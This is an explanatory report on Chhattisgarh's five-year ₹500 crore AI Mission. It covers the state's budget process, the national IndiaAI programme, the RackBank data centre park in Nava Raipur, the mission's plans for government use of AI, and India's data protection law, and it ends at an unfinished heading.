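# Chhattisgarh's ₹500 crore AI Mission

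## Chhattisgarh, the national AI programme and how states approve spending

On 5 August 2026 the cabinet of Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, approved a five-year Artificial Intelligence Mission with an outlay of ₹500 crore (5 billion rupees; one crore is 10 million). The money is for training labs and research centres, help for startups, AI courses for students and officials, and AI-based public services. Deputy Chief Minister Arun Sao said the mission was aligned with the IndiaAI Mission, the national government's AI programme, according to Outlook Business' *Chhattisgarh to spend 500 crore on AI mission over next five years*.

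The decision's force depends on how Indian states vote and release money. The meaning of "aligned" will affect how much help the state can expect from the central government.

### The state

Chhattisgarh became a state in 2000, when Parliament separated it from Madhya Pradesh. The 2011 census, India's last completed one, counted 25.5 million people there. About 77% lived in rural areas, compared with 69% nationally. About 31% belonged to Scheduled Tribes, indigenous communities with special constitutional protections, compared with less than 9% nationally. Dividing the state's 2025-26 output by its output per head gives a more recent population estimate of about 31 million. Both figures are from PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi non-profit that analyses Indian legislatures and budgets.

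Chhattisgarh's output per head was an estimated ₹203,196 in 2025-26, about 19% below the Indian average of ₹251,393. The state's economy is growing at 8.1% after inflation, slightly faster than India's at 7.4%. Manufacturing makes up 46% of the state's economy, services 33% and agriculture 21%. These shares add up to 100%, so one of them must include mining, presumably manufacturing.

Chhattisgarh's government expects ₹19,000 crore from mining in 2026-27, which is 13% of its revenue and about three-quarters of its own non-tax revenue. Another 46% of its revenue comes from the central government, as a share of national taxes and as grants.

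### How a state programme gets its money

The public usually first hears of a new programme in the budget speech, which the state's finance minister gives each year shortly before the financial year begins on 1 April. Finance Minister O.P. Choudhary presented the 2026-27 budget on 24 February 2026, and it included the AI programme under the name Chief Minister AI Mission. By including a scheme in the speech, the government tells departments and the public what it intends to do, but this does not yet authorise any spending.

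That power comes from the elected Legislative Assembly. Under Article 203 of the Indian constitution, ministers submit their planned spending to the assembly as "demands for grants", which members can accept, refuse or cut, but not raise. The assembly then passes an Appropriation Act under Article 204, which allows the government to draw the approved sums from the Consolidated Fund, the account that holds the state's revenue and loans. The permission lasts one financial year, so any money a department has not spent by 31 March lapses. A department that needs more during the year must submit a supplementary demand to the assembly.

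A budget line does not specify what officials should build, so a department works out a scheme with its parts, duration and total cost, the finance department examines it, and the cabinet approves it. The cabinet approved the AI Mission more than five months after the budget speech. A cabinet can also approve a scheme first and look for budget money afterwards.

Then the finance department releases funds during the year, and the department in charge sanctions particular purchases and grants. On the day it approved the AI Mission, the cabinet also changed this last stage. For schemes that the state funds itself, it adopted a "single nodal agency" model, copied from the one the central government uses for schemes it shares with the states. IANS's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026) describes a centralised "mother account". Under the central government's version,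 one agency holds a scheme's main account, and the offices and institutions doing the work draw on it when they have bills to pay, instead of each holding a balance. The AI Mission is a state scheme, so it should fall under the new arrangement.

The cabinet's approval in August was mostly an instruction to the state's own departments. They can now write guidelines, set up committees and invite bids for a programme along the approved lines, planning around a total of ₹500 crore. The approval appropriates nothing for the later years, so the assembly will have to vote money for the mission in each budget up to the end of the decade. The cabinet can shrink, rename or close the scheme by taking another decision, since there is no statute to repeal. The next assembly election is due around the end of 2028, roughly halfway through the mission. A college or startup has no right to a lab or a grant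 until it has a contract or sanction order in its name.

A government with a majority seldom loses a budget vote, so the mission is more likely to face small yearly provisions and slow spending than outright refusal. Chhattisgarh has a recent record of slow spending. According to PRS Legislative Research, the state's total spending in 2025-26 was on course to be 5% below budget, but capital outlay, which creates assets, was on course to be 38% below. The shortfall in water supply and sanitation was 82%. Water projects are not closely comparable to classroom computers, and day-to-day spending was slightly above plan. But the mission has to equip labs and centres before it can teach in them, so part of its budget is the kind of capital spending that has fallen short.

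### The IndiaAI Mission

The national programme is about 21 times as large as Chhattisgarh's. The central government's cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, according to *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to Parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) puts the outlay at ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. IndiaAI, a division of the ministry, runs the programme. Its money is also released yearly, and the allocation for 2025-26 was ₹2,000 crore, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network*.

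The mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. The most recent figures for several of them come from a parliamentary reply by Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, which ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

1. Computing. Private cloud companies offer graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and the government subsidises the hourly rent.
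2. Foundation models. The government supports Indian teams that build general-purpose models. By August 2026 it had picked 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The teams keep the intellectual property.
3. Datasets. A public platform called AIKosh had more than 5,500 datasets and 251 models in December 2025.
4. Applications. IndiaAI runs contests for AI tools that public bodies can use. Eleven contests had produced 62 prototypes by August 2026, and public institutions were using 20 of the solutions.
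5. Skills. The FutureSkills pillar pays for student fellowships and for training labs in smaller cities. Its fellowship target is 13,500 students. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, gives the number awarded so far as 686.
6. Startup financing. The aim is risk capital for AI companies from prototype to market. The one programme that Press Information Bureau described at the end of 2025 was more modest, and helped ten startups expand into Europe.
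7. Safe and trusted AI. Thirteen research projects are under way on subjects such as auditing, privacy and bias. One of them is in Chhattisgarh, at the National Institute of Technology Raipur, where researchers are working on bias in health care systems.

The computing pillar has moved furthest beyond its original target, and it might be the most useful one for a state with few chips of its own. In August 2024, IndiaAI invited cloud companies to supply 10,000 GPUs. Qualified bidders offered 18,693, of which 14,461 were already installed. Their prices averaged ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, which MeitY put at 42% below the market, and ₹150 for the more powerful chips. By December 2025 the pool had grown to 38,000 GPUs, and users paid a subsidised ₹65 per GPU-hour. At that rate, running one chip continuously for a year costs about ₹5.7 lakh.

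Take-up looks low for the size of the pool. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 chips continuously for just over ten days. Either the count leaves out the largest model-building projects, or most of the capacity serves other customers or stands idle. In any case, an applicant from Raipur does not seem to face a queue for chips. The government has meanwhile ordered its own large AI computer for a data centre in Delhi.

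Two other parts of the national programme share their names with things Chhattisgarh has promised. One is the network of Data and AI Labs, training rooms where students learn to label and clean data and apply simple data science. Of the 570 planned labs, 543 will be in vocational institutes and polytechnics across all states and union territories, and 27 will be in centres of NIELIT, a national electronics training institute, according to Skill Reporter's *543 AI Labs To Be Established in ITIs and Polytechnics*. IMPRI puts the central support for a NIELIT lab at ₹68.98 lakh over three years.

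The other is a scheme for 58 AI Centres of Excellence, which the central government is setting up with states and industry partners. By August 2026 work had started on 22 of them, in 13 states and union territories. A centre in Bhubaneswar, the capital of neighbouring Odisha, is one example of the procedure. By Blue Cloud's own account, carried in India Education Diary's *Blue Cloud Softech Solutions Confirmed as Industry Partner for the IndiaAI Centre* (2026), the Odisha government recommended the centre, the ministry approved it in principle, and a national technology-parks agency then confirmed the company as industry partner. The formal agreement was still to come.

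The national cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission for five years, ending in March 2029. Prasada's August reply, as ANI reported it, described the existing programme and mentioned no successor. Chhattisgarh's five-year mission is due to last until 2031. Unless the central government extends or replaces the IndiaAI Mission, the state's mission will continue for about two years after the national programme it is aligned with has ended.

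### What "aligned" can mean

In its weakest sense, alignment means that a state has arranged its plans under the same headings as the national programme. Chhattisgarh has clearly done that. Its labs and training correspond to the FutureSkills pillar, its startup support to startup financing, and its AI-based public services to application development. Its headline targets don't include chips or home-grown models, which take up much of the national effort. This sort of alignment doesn't cost the state anything, but it doesn't bring in any money by itself either.

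A state can also use what the national programme offers. Its universities and startups can apply for GPU time at the subsidised rate and get datasets from AIKosh. This could save a lot of money, but it does not require a state mission.

The stronger forms involve an agreement. Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, named a department and a state-owned company to carry out the IndiaAI Mission there, and the company exchanged a memorandum of understanding with Digital India Corporation, the central body that houses IndiaAI. Of the 65 labs planned in the state, three were already in place at the time of the agreement, the state had approved 49 more and work on them had begun, and 13 still needed a location. Andhra Pradesh's governance agency is instead running a contest with IndiaAI for AI tools that the state's departments want.

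Nothing comparable is on record for Chhattisgarh. Accounts of the August briefing do not report Sao announcing an agreement with IndiaAI or a central contribution to the ₹500 crore. Hindustan Times' *Chhattisgarh cabinet clears ₹500 crore AI Mission; to support over 300 startups* (2026) uses the same phrase about alignment in its summary. On present evidence, the weak reading is safer, though an agreement could still follow.

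The difference would show in the labs and centres. According to central government figures, Tamil Nadu was allotted two centres and 18 labs, and Gujarat two centres and 37 labs (Free Press Journal, *IndiaAI Mission Gives Gujarat Massive AI Boost*, for the Gujarat figures). Neither the national totals nor the state's announcements give a figure for Chhattisgarh. It should have some of the 543 labs, since these are meant for every state, but it has none of the 27 NIELIT labs on the list MeitY gave Parliament in February 2025.

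At a rough guess, Chhattisgarh's share of the labs is probably in the teens or lower. An equal split among India's 28 states and eight union territories would give each about 15 labs and one or two centres. Tamil Nadu, which had nearly three times Chhattisgarh's population at the last census, got only three more labs than that.

It is also unclear whether the state counts these towards its own targets of 100 labs and five centres. Ankit Anand, speaking for the state's IT department in The Hitavada's *CG emerging as a leading State in technology-driven devpt*, said that the mission would establish Centres of Excellence and AI Data Labs. That suggests new facilities, but it could also describe a nationally funded lab in a Chhattisgarh polytechnic. Counting national labs would make little difference, because even 15 of them would leave 85 for the state to set up. Counting national centres could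 matter much more, because two would make up two-fifths of the target.

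## The data centre park and the budget promise, May 2025 to February 2026

Chhattisgarh's best-known AI project is older than the mission, and the investment in it is supposed to be private. On 3 May 2025 Chief Minister Vishnu Deo Sai laid the foundation of an AI data centre park in Nava Raipur, a planned city next to the state capital, Raipur. A data centre is a building full of servers, and one meant for AI holds large numbers of GPUs, which need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers. RackBank Datacenters, based in Indore in neighbouring Madhya Pradesh, is developing the park and will run it. Officials called it the first of its kind in India, according to ThePrint's *C'garh CM envisions Raipur as Digital India's heartbeat*.

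### Whether the park has opened

Several reports gave the impression that Sai had opened a finished building. The Tribune reported in *Chhattisgarh's first AI Datacentre Park inaugurated by CM Vishnu Deo Sai* that the park "has been built" with an initial investment of ₹1,000 crore. RackBank called the event an inauguration on its blog. Singh also wrote in *Chhattisgarh strengthens digital transformation with AI data centre park* that Sai had inaugurated the park, but said it would be built in four phases.

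In fact, construction had only begun. The state government announced a foundation stone. W.Media's *RackBank launches AI Data Center Park in Chhattisgarh* (2025) reports that RackBank's press statement described a facility still under construction, and Developing Telecoms' *RackBank claims first for new Indian data centre campus* reports that the company said it had "broken ground". The Tribune's story also drew on a company statement, so "being built" probably became "built" at some point.

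The figures are harder to establish because the state and the company gave different ones, and the company has since changed some of its own.

| | State officials, May 2025 | RackBank, at the launch | RackBank's website, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Includes a 2.7-hectare special economic zone | 13.5 acres (5.5 hectares) | 14 acres, with first refusal on 100 more |
| Starting capacity | 5 megawatts | 80 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
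| Planned capacity | 150 megawatts | 160 megawatts | 2,000 megawatts by 2028 |
| GPUs | – | 100,000 | More than 60,000 |
| Investment | A further ₹2,000 crore later | ₹1,000 crore, rising to ₹3,000 crore | – |
| Jobs | 500 direct, 1,500 indirect | More than 3,000, direct and indirect | – |

RackBank announced ₹1,000 crore at first and up to ₹3,000 crore within five years. The "further" ₹2,000 crore cited by officials is the difference between the two, so the figures agree. These are only announced sums, and nobody has published what the company has spent so far.

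The starting capacities of 5 and 80 megawatts could both be right if the first phase is to start with one small data centre and expand in steps. Indian Infrastructure's *Chhattisgarh government to establish India's first AI-based SEZ in Nava Raipur* supports that reading, as it describes one data centre of 150,000 square feet, followed by four with a combined 80 megawatts. The officials' figure of 5 megawatts is the safer estimate of near-term capacity.

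The original GPU count looks too high. Dividing 80 megawatts among 100,000 chips leaves 800 watts for each. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts, not counting its share of the power used by the server, network and cooling. RackBank's *Building India's AI Foundation* gives a more believable figure of 60,000 or more GPUs on the same 80 megawatts.

Singh projects much slower hiring than the officials did, with about 200 jobs within five years and 500 later. Even 500 direct jobs would work out to ₹2 crore of initial investment per job. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so the park was always unlikely to do much for employment in a state of about 31 million. RackBank also planned training courses with the state's vocational institutes, polytechnics and engineering colleges, and these could overlap with the courses the mission is now supposed to provide.

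Companies in a special economic zone get tax and customs concessions, which matter to a business that imports most of its hardware. RackBank expects faster import clearance, lower duties and the freedom to bill customers in foreign currency. The central government approved a 2.7-hectare zone for a private company's IT project in Nava Raipur on 4 June 2025 and then notified it, according to TaxTMI's *Central Government Notifies 2.70-Hectare SEZ for IT/ITES Under SEZ Act 2005*. The size and location match RackBank's project. So the zone did not yet legally exist when the ceremony took place a month earlier, and it covers about half of the 13.5-acre site.

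### What was running by late 2026

Probably no data centre capacity of any size was in service at RackBank's Nava Raipur site by November 2026. That month, *RackBank Nava Raipur*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, still listed the site as under construction. The entry could be out of date, since the only event it records is the ground-breaking of May 2025, but RackBank's own material also suggests this. *Inside India's First AI GigaCampus*, a company blog post from December 2025, mentions a live 132-kilovolt substation and shows an artist's aerial view of the campus, but names no data hall in service. *Raipur (CEN1)*, the company's page for the site, uses the future tense for all the capacity it promises, which is 20 megawatts growing to 500 by 2027 and 2,000 by 2028.

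A small first hall might be operating unannounced, though that would be unusual for RackBank, which called its ground-breaking an inauguration. The 2028 target is 400 times the capacity that officials expected at the start. RackBank has 14 acres of the land for it and the right of first refusal on the rest, which is most of the site.

The park's delay matters less for the AI Mission than it seems, because local startups and universities can already apply for subsidised GPUs from the national pool. Jaideep Ghosh, a former partner at the consultancy KPMG India, told Singh that affordable computing for startups would be critical to the park's success. Neither the state nor RackBank appears to have announced a discount for startups or a block of capacity for government departments. Without a discount, a startup in Raipur would have little reason to prefer local GPUs to those in Mumbai.

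Even so, the state has kept the park at the centre of its AI publicity. At its stall at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it advertised the park as "being developed" with a "proposed" investment of about ₹1,000 crore, according to Indian Masterminds' *Chhattisgarh Unveils ₹1,000 Crore AI Data Center Park at AI Impact Summit*. Later that month, the state made its first large promise of its own money for AI.

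### Five missions at ₹100 crore a year

Finance Minister Choudhary's budget of 24 February 2026, the current government's third, contained twelve new schemes and five "Chief Minister's missions", according to News On AIR's *Chhattisgarh FM O.P. Choudhary presents Budget for year 2026-27* (2026). The missions cover AI, tourism, sports, infrastructure, and startups together with job skills. Choudhary argued that normal growth would not develop the state as fast as the government wanted, and that the state needed "focused, mission-mode execution" in a few chosen fields. In Indian government usage, mission mode generally means a programme with its own targets, deadline and management, separate from a department's routine work.

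Choudhary said that each of the five missions would get "at least Rs 100 crore annually" for five years, according to Rediff's *Chhattisgarh Budget* (2026).

The minister said the AI Mission's general aim was to make Chhattisgarh a leader in emerging technologies. It would train young people, encourage startups that use AI, and spread the use of AI in government, farming, health care and industry. In February the mission had a budget but no detailed plan. The reported speech included no numbers for labs, students or startups, which came later.

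Five years at ₹100 crore comes to ₹500 crore, the outlay the cabinet approved in August. The February promise had said "at least", which left room for a larger sum, but the cabinet settled on the minimum.

The mission's flat ₹100 crore a year will also lose value to inflation, which at 4% would leave the fifth instalment buying about 15% less than the first. The first year is short because the cabinet approved the mission in August and any money the assembly voted for 2026-27 lapses on 31 March 2027. If the department cannot spend its first ₹100 crore in those eight months, the government will have to add the remainder to a later budget or the mission will cost less than ₹500 crore.

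Bhupesh Baghel, a former chief minister from the opposition Congress party, called the budget a "ChatGPT Budget", NewsDrum reported. This seems to have been a jibe at Choudhary's speech, not an argument about the AI Mission.

### How large the sum is

The state planned to spend ₹172,000 crore in 2026-27, not counting debt repayment. The AI Mission's ₹100 crore is about 0.06% of that, or roughly ₹32 per resident. All five missions together would take about 0.3%.

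Krishak Unnati Yojana, which supports farmers' incomes, has ₹10,000 crore for the year, a hundred times the AI Mission's share. Mahtari Vandan Yojana, which pays married women a monthly cash benefit, has ₹8,200 crore. At that rate, it pays out the equivalent of the AI Mission's yearly minimum in four and a half days and the mission's five-year outlay in a little over three weeks.

Smaller items make a fairer comparison with the AI Mission than cash transfers to millions of people. The same budget gave ₹100 crore to subsidies for electric vehicles. According to Chhattisgarh Top News' *After 'GYAN' and 'GATI' Now 'SANKALP' Budget in Chhattisgarh* (2026), it also gave ₹100 crore to putting power lines underground in Raipur, ₹100 crore to cashless medical treatment for state employees, and ₹475 crore to the Public Relations Department for publicising government schemes. That one-year publicity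 allocation is close to the ₹500 crore the state has promised for AI over five years.

These comparisons make it hard to describe AI as one of the government's main spending priorities, but they don't show that ₹500 crore is too little. Training courses and software can be cheap compared with roads, and the right amount depends on what the state wants to buy.

### The missing budget line

It is unclear whether the IT department's demand for grants for 2026-27 includes a line for the AI Mission. Choudhary used the future tense ("we will allocate"), while press reports mentioned a "provision" for the missions without giving a budget head.

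Halder, who compiled a list of 172 scheme allocations for IMPRI, has four lines under the Department of Electronics and Information Technology, and none of them is the AI Mission:

- BharatNet, rural broadband: ₹280 crore
- Digital Chhattisgarh Mission: ₹165 crore
- modernising the state data centre: ₹110 crore
- e-District, online certificates and services: ₹82 crore

The mission's absence from the list does not show that it had no money. The list also omits the other four new missions and a new ₹200 crore scheme for improving towns, which PRS Legislative Research reports that the budget did fund. It seems to cover new schemes poorly in general. It also puts the state's food assistance scheme at ₹6,500 crore, while PRS and the report of Choudhary's speech put it at ₹5,000 crore.

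Its four IT lines, though, add up to ₹637 crore. If those figures are roughly right, another ₹100 crore would enlarge the department's listed schemes by about a sixth. That is a very small sum in the state budget, but it would mean substantial new work for the officials who have to spend it.

If the mission does not have its own budget line, the government would have to move money from another head or submit a supplementary demand, and either would take time out of an already short first year.

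### What the state's spending record suggests

Chhattisgarh has recently kept its running costs close to budget but spent far less than planned on capital projects. In 2025-26 it budgeted ₹26,341 crore for capital outlay but, by its revised estimate, expected to spend ₹16,300 crore, 38% less. Spending on roads and bridges was 36% below plan. Revenue expenditure, which covers running costs such as salaries, pensions, interest and subsidies, was 1% above its budget of ₹138,196 crore. For 2026-27 the state has budgeted ₹26,500 crore for capital outlay, almost the same as its original budget for 2025-26.

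This is only a partial guide to the AI Mission. Roads, pipes and canals can be delayed for years by the need for land, clearances and contractors, which a computer room in an existing college mostly does not require. The mission also has to pay for teaching, startup support and software services, much of which counts as revenue expenditure. The equipment might too, because a grant in Indian government accounts normally counts as revenue expenditure, even when the recipient uses it to buy computers. If the department funds the labs through grants to colleges, the spending will not appear under capital outlay.

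The overall figure for revenue expenditure is good, but results varied widely by sector. Combining both kinds of spending, the state expected to spend 35% more than budgeted on agriculture in 2025-26, but 18% less on education, sports and culture and 12% less on health. Salaries and farm payments go out more or less automatically. A new training programme needs officials to write rules, choose providers and approve bills, so its spending may turn out more like education spending than like the revenue total. These figures are revised estimates for a single year, and the final accounts could differ.

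The state is also short of money. Its receipts in 2025-26 were on course to be 8% below budget, and a planned revenue surplus of ₹2,804 crore had become a deficit of about ₹10,000 crore. In 2026-27, salaries, pensions and interest will take 40% of revenue receipts, and Krishak Unnati, Mahtari Vandan and power subsidies another 17%. Cutting the AI Mission would save almost nothing, which gives it some protection, but it would be easy to postpone because no household yet depends on it for a monthly payment. If its spending fell short every year by the same proportion as capital outlay did in 2025-26, it would spend about ₹310 crore of its ₹500 crore.

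## The IT department's plan and its rules for safe use, July 2026

Officials presented the AI Mission's first detailed plan, a "vision document", on 1 July 2026, when Chief Minister Sai chaired a review of the Department of Electronics and Information Technology in Nava Raipur. The department's secretary, Ankit Anand, briefed reporters later that month. The state does not seem to have published the document, so press accounts of the two events are the best available sources on its contents.

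### Five areas of work

Patrika's *Chhattisgarh* (2026) has the fullest account of the 1 July meeting. The plan had five areas:

- Skills. Schools would hold AI awareness programmes and hackathons and set up AI and robotics clubs. Colleges would offer AI certificates and grants for student projects, vocational institutes would get AI labs, and universities would get Centres of Excellence.
- Innovation and startups. The state would support AI data labs, datasets and research projects, and give startups cloud computing and seed money.
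- Public awareness. Every citizen should be able to learn about AI in their own language.
- Safe and responsible AI. The state would write an AI policy covering data security, privacy and audits.
- AI in government. Departments would use AI in their own work and in services to the public.

Sai told the meeting that the aim was to raise people's incomes and the productivity of businesses, not just to adopt new technology. The reported plan has no measure of either. When the cabinet approved the mission in August, it set numerical targets for skills, startups and government services, but none for public awareness or safe AI, which Sai had called a top priority.

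Anand's briefing, which The Hitavada reported on 24 July, was mostly about digital systems the state already runs, with a few items on AI. The department proposes "Centres of Entrepreneurship" for AI, medical technology based on forest and medicinal products, smart cities and smart agriculture. It is unclear whether these are separate from the mission's Centres of Excellence. A "Cloud First Policy" is meant to strengthen secure cloud services and data protection.

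In between, ministers attended a two-day cabinet training camp at the Indian Institute of Management in Raipur that covered AI and digital governance, according to Oneindia's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Reflection Camp At IIM Raipur* (2026).

### From a roadmap to a working service

Government use is the part of the plan most residents would notice. Each department is to start by writing its own AI roadmap, which would normally list the tasks where software might help, the data each task needs and the order in which to try them. Separate roadmaps make sense because a health department and a mining department would have few uses for AI in common, but they could also lead to 35 departments each buying their own chatbot.

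Departments will then appoint AI nodal officers. In Indian administration, a nodal officer is the named official responsible for a subject within a department and for dealing with other departments about it. The post is often an extra duty for someone who already has a full-time job, and an officer who cannot judge a supplier's claims will have to take them on trust. The state's new IT fellowship, which will train 50 people and give them experience inside departments, could help a little.

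The next goal is to start pilot projects, according to Patrika, which names no departments and no test that a pilot must pass before the state expands it. The most informative pilot would run the software alongside the normal process for a few months without acting on its output, then compare its answers with those of experienced officials. This would reveal much more than a pilot that only shows the software running.

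The main product is to be "decision-support systems" in various departments. Such a system summarises a file, ranks cases or flags a possible problem, and an official makes the decision. The risk depends on the decision being made. A chatbot that gives the wrong office address wastes someone's afternoon, while software that wrongly marks a family as too rich for subsidised rice can leave it without that food for months. The reported plan does not distinguish between these uses by risk, and neither does the cabinet's later target of more than 50 services.

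The state intends to use Bhashini, the central government's translation platform, for services in local languages. Other websites and apps can connect to Bhashini's speech recognition, machine translation and speech synthesis. A resident could ask a question aloud, and the software would transcribe and translate it, then translate the answer back and read it out. This could help people who read little or no Hindi.

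Translation quality will vary by language. Developers of Indian language tools have concentrated on the 22 languages listed in the constitution's Eighth Schedule. Chhattisgarhi, the state's most widely spoken language, is not on that list, and neither are Gondi and Halbi, which many people speak in the tribal south. Officials have not said which languages they will offer first or how they will test the translations. An error in the income limit for a pension would do more harm than one in a bus timetable.

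### The portal, the data exchange and the network

New AI services would probably reach the public through Seva Setu, the state's online portal for certificates, licences and benefits. Sai launched an upgraded version on 29 April 2026, and it now has 564 services from 35 departments. In July 2025 the state had 85 online services and planned to add 250, according to Indian Masterminds' *Chhattisgarh*. The portal has grown much faster than planned, though part of the increase may be existing services moved from departments' own sites.

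Residents filed more than 85 lakh (8.5 million) applications through Seva Setu in two and a half years, and departments resolved more than 78 lakh, or about 92%. "Resolved" presumably includes rejections. Roughly 34 lakh applications a year create plenty of routine work for AI, such as checking whether a form is complete, but at that volume even a small error rate would affect many applications. If software screened every application and wrongly recommended rejecting 1%, and officials followed its recommendations, about 34,000 applications a year would be wrongly rejected.

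The portal relies on Digital Dwaar, a data exchange built by the Chhattisgarh Infotech Promotion Society (CHiPS), the state agency that runs many of its digital projects. A department connects its database to the exchange through a standard interface. Other departments can then request records and receive them if they have clearance, according to *3 Crore Citizens Empowered* (2026) by NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank. An office handling a scholarship could use the exchange to check a caste or income certificate directly instead of asking the student for a copy. A department could also compare its list of beneficiaries with vehicle, land or tax records.

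CHiPS already uses some AI. Its Atal Monitoring Portal collects figures on 193 schemes from all 33 districts and turns them into charts and "AI-powered reports" for officials. Its website for business approvals has a chatbot. NITI Aayog credits the monitoring portal with cutting data processing time by 40% and raising accuracy by 30%, but doesn't explain how these changes were measured. Some of the data is still uploaded in Excel files. The portal checks these for quality, but software can't detect a wrong number that looks plausible.

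Many villages also need a better connection before online services are much use there. Anand said that 1,273 mobile towers had gone into service since January 2024 under a centrally funded programme for remote areas. Three weeks earlier, officials had told Sai the number was about a thousand, which may be a rougher count. The central government has approved another 577. By 1 July the state had allotted land for 406 of these, and it planned to settle the other 171 within a month. The two groups total 1,850 towers, or 37% of the 5,000 that Sai set as a target in July 2025, although that target may include towers that phone companies build without a subsidy.

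The central government has approved ₹3,928 crore for the third phase of the BharatNet broadband project in Chhattisgarh, nearly eight times the AI Mission's five-year outlay. The project will link 4,114 gram panchayats (village councils), a little over a third of the state's total, in rings of cable so that a single cut does not disconnect them. It will also extend fibre connections to homes. Over the next few years, the towers and cables may well do more to improve a Bastar farmer's access to government services than anything the AI Mission buys.

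### The promised safeguards

Officials told the July meeting that the state would prepare an AI policy. It would cover data security, citizens' privacy, regular technical audits, and compliance with the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act, India's law on handling personal data.

The state does not appear to have published a draft. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru does not include Chhattisgarh in its list of 17 states and union territories with AI policies or related initiatives, but its research ended in December 2025. Kawale (2026), in *Multiple states roll out independent AI policies to drive investment, jobs*, counted five states with an AI policy at the end of April 2026, probably using a stricter definition. Two months later, officials in Raipur were still describing the state's policy as a future one.

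Nothing in the reported plan requires the pilots to wait for the policy. If the policy is late, departments could sign contracts before it is issued, and would then have to renegotiate them to add a right to inspect the software or a duty to keep records of its errors.

"Regular technical audits" could mean several things. One is a security audit, which Indian government websites already undergo, where a specialist looks for ways to break in. Another is an accuracy audit, where the auditor compares a sample of an AI system's outputs with the true answers and checks whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as women or Scheduled Tribes. The state has not said which kind it intends, who would carry it out or whether the public would see the results.

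### What the DPDP Act requires of a state

The DPDP Act of 2023 applies to anyone, including a state department, who decides why and how to process personal data in digital form. State departments often don't need a person's consent, though companies usually do. Section 7 allows the state to use personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person has previously consented to such use for any benefit, or if the data is in a government register that the central government has notified for the purpose.

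Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), this includes benefits that a state government provides under its own policy or instruction, or pays for from its Consolidated Fund. The AI Mission's services would therefore not need a separate law.

In return, a department has several duties:

- It must protect the data with measures such as encryption, access controls and backups, keep access logs for a year, and write suitable security terms into its suppliers' contracts.
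- After a breach it must inform each affected person without delay, and send the national Data Protection Board a detailed report within 72 hours.
- It must make sure that data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision affecting the person, or to pass it to another body.
- It must publish the contact details of someone who can answer questions about the data.

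A schedule to the rules adds standards for state processing of data, which departments must meet through "appropriate technical and organisational measures", as quoted in DPDP Wiki's *Second Schedule*. Stricter duties apply to a "significant data fiduciary", a body that the central government designates because it handles a lot of data or sensitive data. It must commission a yearly impact assessment and audit, and check that its algorithmic software is not likely to endanger people's rights. Unless the central government designates a Chhattisgarh department, the state's promise of audits goes further than the Act requires. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that a later central order clarified the audit obligations.

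The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child, which affects the mission's work in schools. An AI learning tool will generally need a parent's verifiable consent to collect a pupil's data, although the rules exempt some institutions and purposes under certain conditions.

#### Exemptions

The Act lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds such as security and public order. Unlike companies, state bodies also do not have to erase data once they have finished with it.

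The rights to see and correct personal data matter more for welfare, but they depend on the person having consented to the data's use. Rule 14 describes a request to a body to which the person "has previously given consent". If a department has taken a record from another department's register without asking the person, they may have no right under the Act to get it corrected. However, section 17 seems to imply that people can demand corrections when the state uses data to make decisions about them, so a court may have to settle the question.

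The Act also lifts most duties, including the one on accuracy, when personal data is used to prevent or detect offences or other breaches of the law. A department that searches for ineligible beneficiaries could argue that it is detecting fraud, and the accuracy duty might then not apply in the cases where an error does the most harm. Unlike European data protection law, the Act gives no specific right to human review of an automated decision.

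#### Which duties are in force

Most of the Act is not yet in force. The central government notified the rules in November 2025 and staggered the start dates:

| Start | What applies |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, and a change to the Right to Information Act |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
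| May 2027 | The state's power to use data without fresh consent, and the duties on security, breaches, accuracy, children and audits, along with individual rights and penalties |

Taxmann's *[Analysis] India’s DPDP Act and Rules 2025* places sections 7 to 17 and the main enforcement powers in the last group. DPDP Wiki's *Section 7* gives the date as 13 May 2027, while the Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives 14 May. The AI Mission will operate for about nine months before the Act's main duties bind it. Until then, the main legal limits on a department in Raipur are the constitutional right to privacy and rules for particular kinds of data, such as numbers from the national identity system Aadhaar. Data rules from 2011 remain in force during the transition, as Maheshwari & Co.'s *DPDP Act Compliance Guide 2025* notes,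 but they were written for companies.

The regulator is not ready either. The central government invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board in May 2026, but it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, a ministry official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Consent managers had gained the right to apply to the board for registration the day before (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). If the posts are still empty in May 2027, people will have rights but no working board to complain to. Once penalties apply, the maximum for failing to secure data will be ₹250 crore, half the AI Mission's outlay.

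On 29 May 2026, the central government held a one-day workshop in Raipur for Chhattisgarh's departments on complying with the Act and using national digital services, according to Digital India (2026).

The change to the Right to Information Act, already in force, could make AI systems harder to check. Officials used to be able to withhold certain personal information unless a larger public interest justified releasing it. Now they can refuse simply because the information is personal. Critics quoted in Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* call this a serious threat to transparency. Another clause of the Act still lets an authority release information when the public interest outweighs the harm. But a journalist or activist checking whether software removed the right people from a welfare list needs their names to visit them, and officials can now withhold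 those names more easily.

### What the national guidelines add

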